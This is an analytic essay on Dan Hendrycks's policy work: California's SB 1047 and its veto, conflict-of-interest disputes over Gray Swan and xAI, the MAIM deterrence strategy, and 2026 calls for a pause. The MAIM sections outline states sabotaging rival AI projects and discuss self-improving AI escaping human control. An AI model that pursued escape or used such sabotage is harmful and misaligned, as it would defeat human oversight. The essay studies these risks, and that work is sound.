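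The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, and information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a method for making and releasing a bioweapon. That would count, even though a specialist could have found every paper.

Before training, the bill would require a developer to protect the model from theft, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a written safety protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Each year from 2026, an independent auditor would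 check the developer's compliance, and a senior officer would sign a statement on compliance for the attorney general. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Other provisions protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also called for a public cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

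The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care, and ask a court for damages or an order to stop. It allowed fines only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and capped them at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

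### What the amendments gave away

Earlier, stricter drafts required "reasonable assurance" of safety, made developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to receive the certificates. In August 2024 Wiener changed the standard to reasonable care, dropped the perjury penalty and the division, and limited fines to cases of harm or imminent threat. He also permanently fixed the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning so that no agency could later extend the duties to small developers.

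Some of these changes responded to a July letter in which Anthropic (2024) told legislators it would support the bill if they amended it. The limit on fines was the largest concession. A fine imposed after mass casualties comes too late to prevent them, so the state would have had to rely mostly on audits, public protocols and the threat of a court order before any harm occurred. As Kohler (2024) reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, some advocates considered the result a watered-down compromise, although Anthropic later gave it measured support.

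### The fight over the bill

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI Hendrycks was advising. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Y Combinator joined more than 130 founders in a letter warning that vague language could "kill California tech" (The Markup, 2024). Hendrycks responded that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever it contained, as quoted in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). That may be true of some, but it doesn't address the opposition from academics and Democratic members of Congress.

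In a commentary for Fortune, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) defended open models, which anyone can download and modify. She argued that programmers would not build on a model that its maker might have to switch off, and that a developer cannot foresee every use of its work. She expected universities, which depend on open models, to suffer most.

In the final text, the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so no company would have had to delete a model from a student's computer. This answers the "kill switch" objection as Li put it. Her point about foresight is harder to rebut. A developer had to consider what others might do to its model, including removing its safeguards, and it cannot recall an open model after release. If tests showed that a very capable model could help make a bioweapon once someone had removed its safeguards, the developer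 might have been unable to release it openly at all. The sponsors would have called that the purpose of the law, but it would still have restricted open models, though only the most expensive ones.

Li and others also wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI, such as deepfakes, instead of the models. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with those uses and said, "You can't do everything in one bill." He also wanted to start with the developer because someone planning a biological attack will not obey a rule about the proper use of AI, whereas the company that trains the model can test it and add safeguards beforehand.

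Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought the science of AI safety was not developed enough to support legal requirements. She and seven other House Democrats opposed the bill, as did the former speaker Nancy Pelosi. Gandhi replied for Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill required only reasonable care, not any particular test, and that the leading companies had already promised the White House they would do safety testing. But this flexibility meant that a developer could not be sure a jury would later find its precautions reasonable.

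OpenAI argued that the federal government should set rules on national security. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called for a clear federal framework in a letter described in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law, but Congress had not passed one, and he noted that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of his bill.

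The only federal rules came from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. Hendrycks said the bill would turn much of what companies were doing under that order into law, which a later administration could not simply rescind. According to *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Quach, 2024), fear that the order would be reversed was a main motive for the bill. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the sponsors had feared.

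### The veto

The Assembly passed the final text 49 to 15 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it 29 to 9 the next day, according to the Wiener's office release on the Assembly vote and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

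Newsom was right that the bill left a gap for small models. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have remained, so the law could not have covered a cheap model, however dangerous. This gap is less convincing as a reason for a veto, because the sponsors had set the minimum to spare small developers, whom the bill's opponents said they wanted to protect, and the veto left expensive models without these rules too. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

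Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53, which became law in 2025, kept SB 1047's published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster, but dropped the requirement to be able to shut a model down.

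### The Gray Swan accusation

On 16 July 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks testified for SB 1047, Gray Swan AI announced its public launch. Its first products were Shade, a tool for testing AI models, and Cygnet, a language model protected by the circuit breakers he had helped invent. He owned part of the company, and its website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

Three days later, Brandon Gorrell described a possible conflict of interest in the online magazine Pirate Wires (2024). The bill would require developers to test their models and hire auditors, which would create a market for safety tools. Hendrycks had helped write the bill while owning part of Gray Swan, which sold such tools. Gorrell alleged that Hendrycks's shares might rise in value, and that he would gain great power over the industry if Gray Swan's tools became the accepted standard for judging whether a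 model was safe.

Hendrycks had already answered similar suggestions online. He said the bill's audits, like an accounting firm's, would check whether a company did what it said it did and would not judge whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that he took no part in any work of that kind. Gorrell replied that an auditor would still need test results to check, and that a developer could buy Shade to produce them.

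On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047, was not an auditing company and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He stayed on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Neither the company nor Gorrell said how large the stake was.

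Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest because he was promoting a law that could have increased demand for what his company, Gray Swan, sold. There is no good evidence that he shaped the bill to enrich himself, but good intentions do not remove the conflict. The timing made it worse, since Gray Swan had not yet launched when he testified on 2 July and members of the public who heard him had little chance of learning about his stake.

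The alleged gain, however, looks small and indirect. The bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, so it could have brought Gray Swan only a handful of customers, and those companies already tested their own models. The final text also mostly supports his description of the audits, which focus on whether a developer followed its procedures, although an auditor assessing "reasonable care" would need some opinion of the tests. He gave up any future profit by divesting within ten days of the launch. It would have been better to divest, or at least to announce the stake, before he campaigned for the bill.

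### Advising the companies

By then Hendrycks had been advising Musk's AI company, xAI, for a year. Musk launched xAI on 12 July 2023, and its website named Hendrycks as an adviser at the launch, as Fortune (2023) reported. Hendrycks had forecast the launch in a 2021 forum post but had not foreseen his own role in it.

Shortly before, the newsletter that Hendrycks edited had warned that a new company of Musk's would probably intensify competition and leave less time for safety. He then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask about the company's approach to safety, and the conversation led to his recruitment. He told TIME that the warning still applied, and that Musk had agreed at their first meeting that "we should not try to win the extinction race". Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year and no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest. He has said that he turned down about $20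 million in xAI shares. People sometimes confuse this figure with his much smaller stake in Gray Swan.

A commenter on an online forum objected to the arrangement in 2023. The commenter wrote that the Center for AI Safety had become a public representative of the whole field after its statement on extinction risk, and needed to be neutral. They argued that politicians and the public would have reason to suspect Hendrycks's motives even if xAI never influenced his judgement. They also saw little sign that xAI's founders took safety seriously, and feared that the company would use Hendrycks's name to look responsible.

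Hendrycks's defence, according to TIME, was that Musk's resources would make xAI a leading developer, and he would rather be there advising on safety. This is a reasonable argument for giving the advice, but it does not explain why he had to give it publicly. The commenter had asked whether he could have advised xAI privately or sent someone else. His $1 salary removes a financial motive but not the public association with Musk. Gray Swan's critics raised similar doubts a year later, when Hendrycks most needed legislators to see him as independent.

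In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models. He again took no equity, and joked that the job paid twelve times as much as xAI, "namely $12 a year instead of $1". He said the role continued his joint research with Scale AI on the safety and capabilities of models, which produced Humanity's Last Exam two months later. Goldman pointed out that the appointment might also help Scale AI with the incoming Trump administration, because Hendrycks was close to Musk. Hendrycks also advised Meta, although it had lobbied against SB 1047.

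### Grok 4 as a test of influence

Hendrycks was still xAI's safety adviser in April 2025, according to a profile by the organisers of a Singapore conference on AI (SCAI, 2025). That July, xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic abuse. The same month, the company released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and the safety tests run on it.

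In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, Al-Sibai collected reactions from researchers at xAI's rivals. Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that xAI had released no information about dangerous-capability evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. He thought it unclear whether Grok had received any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless. He admitted that Google and OpenAI had problems with safety reporting, but said that they, unlike xAI, at least tested their models before release and documented the findings.

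Hendrycks replied on X that it was "false" to say xAI had done no dangerous-capability evaluations. He did not claim that xAI had published the results or that the tests had found Grok 4 safe. Both sides could therefore be right about the main facts if xAI had run some tests but told the public nothing about them. Such tests also would not show that the safeguards worked, because they measure what a model can do rather than what it refuses to do. An anonymous researcher who tried Grok 4 reported finding no meaningful safeguards.

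Barak and Marks worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the system card was missing. The omission is awkward for Hendrycks, who had advised xAI for two years and had backed SB 1047 a year earlier. If the bill had been in force and Grok 4 had met its thresholds, xAI would have had to publish a safety protocol before training the model and send the attorney general an assessment of its dangers within 30 days of release. xAI did not voluntarily publish even a basic account of its tests at launch.

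Hendrycks may have argued privately for publication and lost, and he may have persuaded xAI to run tests it would otherwise have skipped. Musk's support for SB 1047 might be a better sign of Hendrycks's influence, since the bill would have imposed duties on xAI, but Musk had been calling AI dangerous long before they met. The public evidence suggests that Hendrycks had enough access to know what xAI had tested but could not make it meet the ordinary standard of disclosure.

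Hendrycks has since stopped advising AI companies. He now calls for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, which would be hard to reconcile with advising the companies that carry them out.

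## From deterrence in 2025 to a call for a pause in 2026

Twenty months before he called for a pause, Hendrycks argued that a moratorium on AI development would fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treated advanced AI as a matter of national security and drew on Cold War nuclear strategy for ways to manage it. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI. Three months later, Wang left to lead Meta's work on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks).

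Their main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They imagined a company running 10,000 copies of an AI that could do world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if bottlenecks reduced the gain to a factor of ten, the company would make a decade of progress in a year. The country that did this first might gain a lead that no rival could close, or it might lose control of what it had built.

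The strategy has three parts, which the Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a newsletter summary of the paper, sets out roughly as follows:

| Part | Purpose | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Discourage any state from a bid for AI dominance | Threats of sabotage, clear rules for escalation, data centres far from cities |
| Nonproliferation | Keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors | Tracking advanced chips, guarding models like classified intelligence, safeguards against misuse |
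| Competitiveness | Make the country stronger through AI | Military use of AI, domestic chip factories, laws for AI agents, help for workers whom automation displaces |

Nonproliferation was closest to his earlier work. SB 1047 would have made developers protect their models from theft, and circuit breakers were a safeguard against misuse. Competitiveness was newer for him, and included a warning that the United States depended on chips from Taiwan, which China might invade. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm urged policymakers to adopt all three parts, but most of the debate was about deterrence.

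### How the threat is supposed to work

A state that builds superintelligence can threaten every rival's security if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone, including itself, if it doesn't. Both outcomes endanger its rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

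A rival would first have to notice the project. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites, and AI companies have many employees whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack. It is harder to find out what the computers are doing, and in particular whether AI systems have taken over the research. Hendrycks and colleagues described a series of steps a worried state could take:

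1. Spies learn how far the project has got and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the model or its training, so that it turns out worse than its developers expected.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre itself.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The second step resembles Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Hendrycks and colleagues thought states would probably not need to resort to physical strikes, because easier sabotage would be enough.

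The threat is meant to work without anyone carrying it out. A government that expects its rivals to cripple a very expensive project has less reason to start one. It also has less reason to fear that a rival will finish first, since it can cripple the rival's project too. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the great powers were already in this position, whether or not they recognized it, and that the task was to make it stable.

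### Why neither a crash project nor a moratorium

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China did. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that such a programme could succeed only if China did not respond. They argued that a giant government data centre would alarm Beijing and give it an obvious target. On the Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks also rejected a Manhattan Project race as not robust.

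They were just as doubtful about a moratorium. Some of its supporters wanted governments to stop development once tests showed a model had dangerous abilities, such as hacking. But armed forces want those abilities. Without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. Hendrycks and colleagues thought only a credible threat could make restraint last.

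Hendrycks already opposed an AI arms race in 2023, when he looked to international coordination to prevent one. By 2025 he was relying in large part on fear of sabotage. He was also more openly concerned with American strength, and now wanted the United States to compete with China in chips and military AI, though not in a race to superintelligence.

That distinction is hard to keep in practice. The chips and data centres that strengthen an army can also train a more capable model, and Chinese officials would struggle to tell which purpose they served. Much of the competitiveness programme has a large capabilities externality by the rule Hendrycks had proposed for safety research.

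### How far the nuclear comparison holds

MAD and MAIM both rely on fear, but a country that attacks under MAD loses its cities, while one that makes a bid for dominance under MAIM usually loses only its AI project.

This matters because the prize is so large. Let V be the value a government puts on winning, C the cost of trying and s the chance that rivals stop it. Trying looks worthwhile whenever

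(1 − s) × V > C

If the government thinks victory is worth 100 times what it stands to lose, its rivals need a better than 99% chance of stopping it. Nuclear deterrence requires much less certainty, because even a small chance of losing its cities is an enormous risk for the country being deterred. Threats against other targets would raise the government's potential losses, but they would also bring the two countries closer to war.

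In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the analogy between MAIM and MAD. They argued that MAIM is more like a preventive strike on a nuclear programme, because states would attack a weapon while a rival is still developing it. They also doubted that an attacker could reliably disable a project whose computing was spread over many sites.

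David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, was more sympathetic. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he accepted deterrence as a goal but thought recursive self-improvement made a poor red line. It has no sharp beginning, and a state that waited for clear signs of it might act too late, so he wanted earlier and clearer limits.

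Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine that the Center for AI Safety had launched that year. Their case rested largely on comparing deterrence with the alternatives. They argued that states will feel threatened by a rival's bid for superintelligence whatever anyone recommends, so the choice is between a managed standoff and an unmanaged one. This is a good reply to critics who offer nothing better, but it does not resolve Abecassis's complaint, because even a managed standoff needs a limit that both sides recognise in time. The original strategy's clear rules for escalation would help only after the two governments had agreed what counted as a violation.

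AI Frontiers also published criticism of MAIM. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states could observe one another's progress far less reliably than the strategy required. A state might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed making data centres more open to outside inspection. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use fairly easily, but a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and files.

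They proposed building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising strategy but focuses on the danger of escalation. It argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. It also argues that even successful deterrence would slow AI progress without stopping it for good.

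The nonproliferation part of the strategy makes this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted companies to protect their models as closely as governments protect secrets, but the guards, background checks and isolated networks that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs. A company that followed this advice would therefore weaken the gentler forms of deterrence and leave rivals with the violent ones. This seems a more serious problem than the loose fit with nuclear history, because one part of the strategy undermines another.

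Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reduces the argument to three claims and two conclusions. This breakdown is useful because deterrence requires several conditions to hold together. The rival must believe that superintelligence is close and would leave it helpless, it must be willing to attack, and the country under attack must back down when it could retaliate. If the government in Beijing doubted the first of these, deterrence would fail.

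A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter passed on the journalist Robert Wright's point that if forecasts of rapid progress were right, a rational adversary should already have begun sabotaging American projects. The apparent lack of sabotage counts against the claim that MAIM already described the world in 2025. But this evidence is weak, because the best covert sabotage would look like an ordinary failed training run, and China may have expected to steal or copy whatever the Americans built.

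### The call for a pause

On 18 November 2026, Hendrycks appeared on a panel about AGI at The New York Times' DealBook Summit. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. The moderator said that Hendrycks had stopped advising AI companies hours earlier.

The pause would not cover narrow models, such as voice models or AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the pause to make them more reliable, close security holes and help repair critical infrastructure.

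Hendrycks gave a political reason for the change. He said he had once favoured narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, and the country now needed "a more blunt intervention". He also thought the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, so a pause could now be discussed openly in Washington. His complaint about the companies is partly fair, since several of them fought SB 1047, but the narrower SB 53 did become law. His loss of patience with modest rules is understandable, but a stricter rule would still have to overcome the same opponents.

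The proposal fits his view that computing power matters far more to progress than new algorithms, since a limit on the largest training runs restricts computing power. It would do less to limit recursive self-improvement. Unless the rules also covered research, existing models could still be used to search for better training methods in small experiments, and the first large run after the pause might bring a sudden jump in capabilities.

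Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* contains a partial answer. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and sit in buildings that draw as much power as a town. Inspectors could monitor those buildings and track the chips without watching ordinary people.

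However, Hodak's objection gets stronger over time, because as training methods improve, developers need less computing power to build an equally dangerous model. A fixed limit on computing power would gradually stop covering such models, while a falling limit would apply to smaller companies, then universities, and perhaps eventually people with a few machines at home. A pause of several years looks enforceable without mass surveillance, but an indefinite one is much harder to defend on this point unless the government uses the time to find some other protection.

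China is the other difficulty, as Hendrycks himself had said in 2025. An American pause would let Chinese developers continue, and a joint pause would need the verification that he and his co-authors had said was missing. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported in December that Dario Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei warned against delays by the United States alone. Hendrycks could reply that, under MAIM, the United States could pause its own runs and threaten to sabotage any Chinese project that tried to exploit the pause. The pause would then depend on a threat whose reliability critics had disputed for a year.

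Many people who share his worries want something milder than a pause. In July 2026 employees of several AI companies signed a statement asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary. A global pause would also require that ability first, so the two camps could agree on the next few steps even if they disagree about when to stop.

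### The MisAnthropic Statement

On the day of the panel, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Hendrycks's organisation published a second short statement with a long list of signatories. It targeted Anthropic, whose head, Amodei, had signed the first statement in 2023.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". A note above the text concedes that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but says that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

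As Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety pointed out in its announcement that Anthropic was presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. The center added that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules, and that the company had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

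The Center for AI Safety was not entirely consistent about its role. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre said it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the centre had led the effort. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to the centre.

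The group of signatories was unusually broad. It included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal and the heads of PauseAI also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, Hendrycks's co-author on ImageNet-C, and Igor Babuschkin, who had brought Hendrycks into xAI. By 24 November the list had more than 1,000 names.

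Ambiguous wording made some of this agreement possible. A supporter of open models can take "self-serving regulation" to mean strict rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. The Center for AI Safety had nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic had weakened safety bills. Both groups could sign while disagreeing about what the law should require. The list is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic had spread well beyond people who fear extinction, but it is weak evidence that the signers supported a pause.

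Hendrycks's explanation was that the signatories, who disagree on almost everything, all saw the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He had written about a related subject, utilitarianism at AI companies, in his September essay *Suicidal Compassion*. Utilitarians judge an action by its total effect on everyone's well-being, so they might accept a real chance of disaster in exchange for a large enough expected benefit, and might also decide that the world is better off if their own company wins.

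The day after the statement, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), made a more careful argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that could kill everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argued that a company that takes on this responsibility must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that force the choice. This is harder for Anthropic to answer than the charge of hypocrisy, because Soares accepts the company's account of the race for the sake of argument and questions how hard the company has tried to end it.

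Amodei's support for a global freeze is a partial answer, since it shows what change in circumstances he would want. Anthropic had also taken a small step alone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had delayed the start of training on its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. The delay came twelve days after the statement, but the timing is no evidence that the statement caused it.

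The statement did not deter investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks noted that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. The statement may have hurt the company's standing more among its longtime allies. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped create it.
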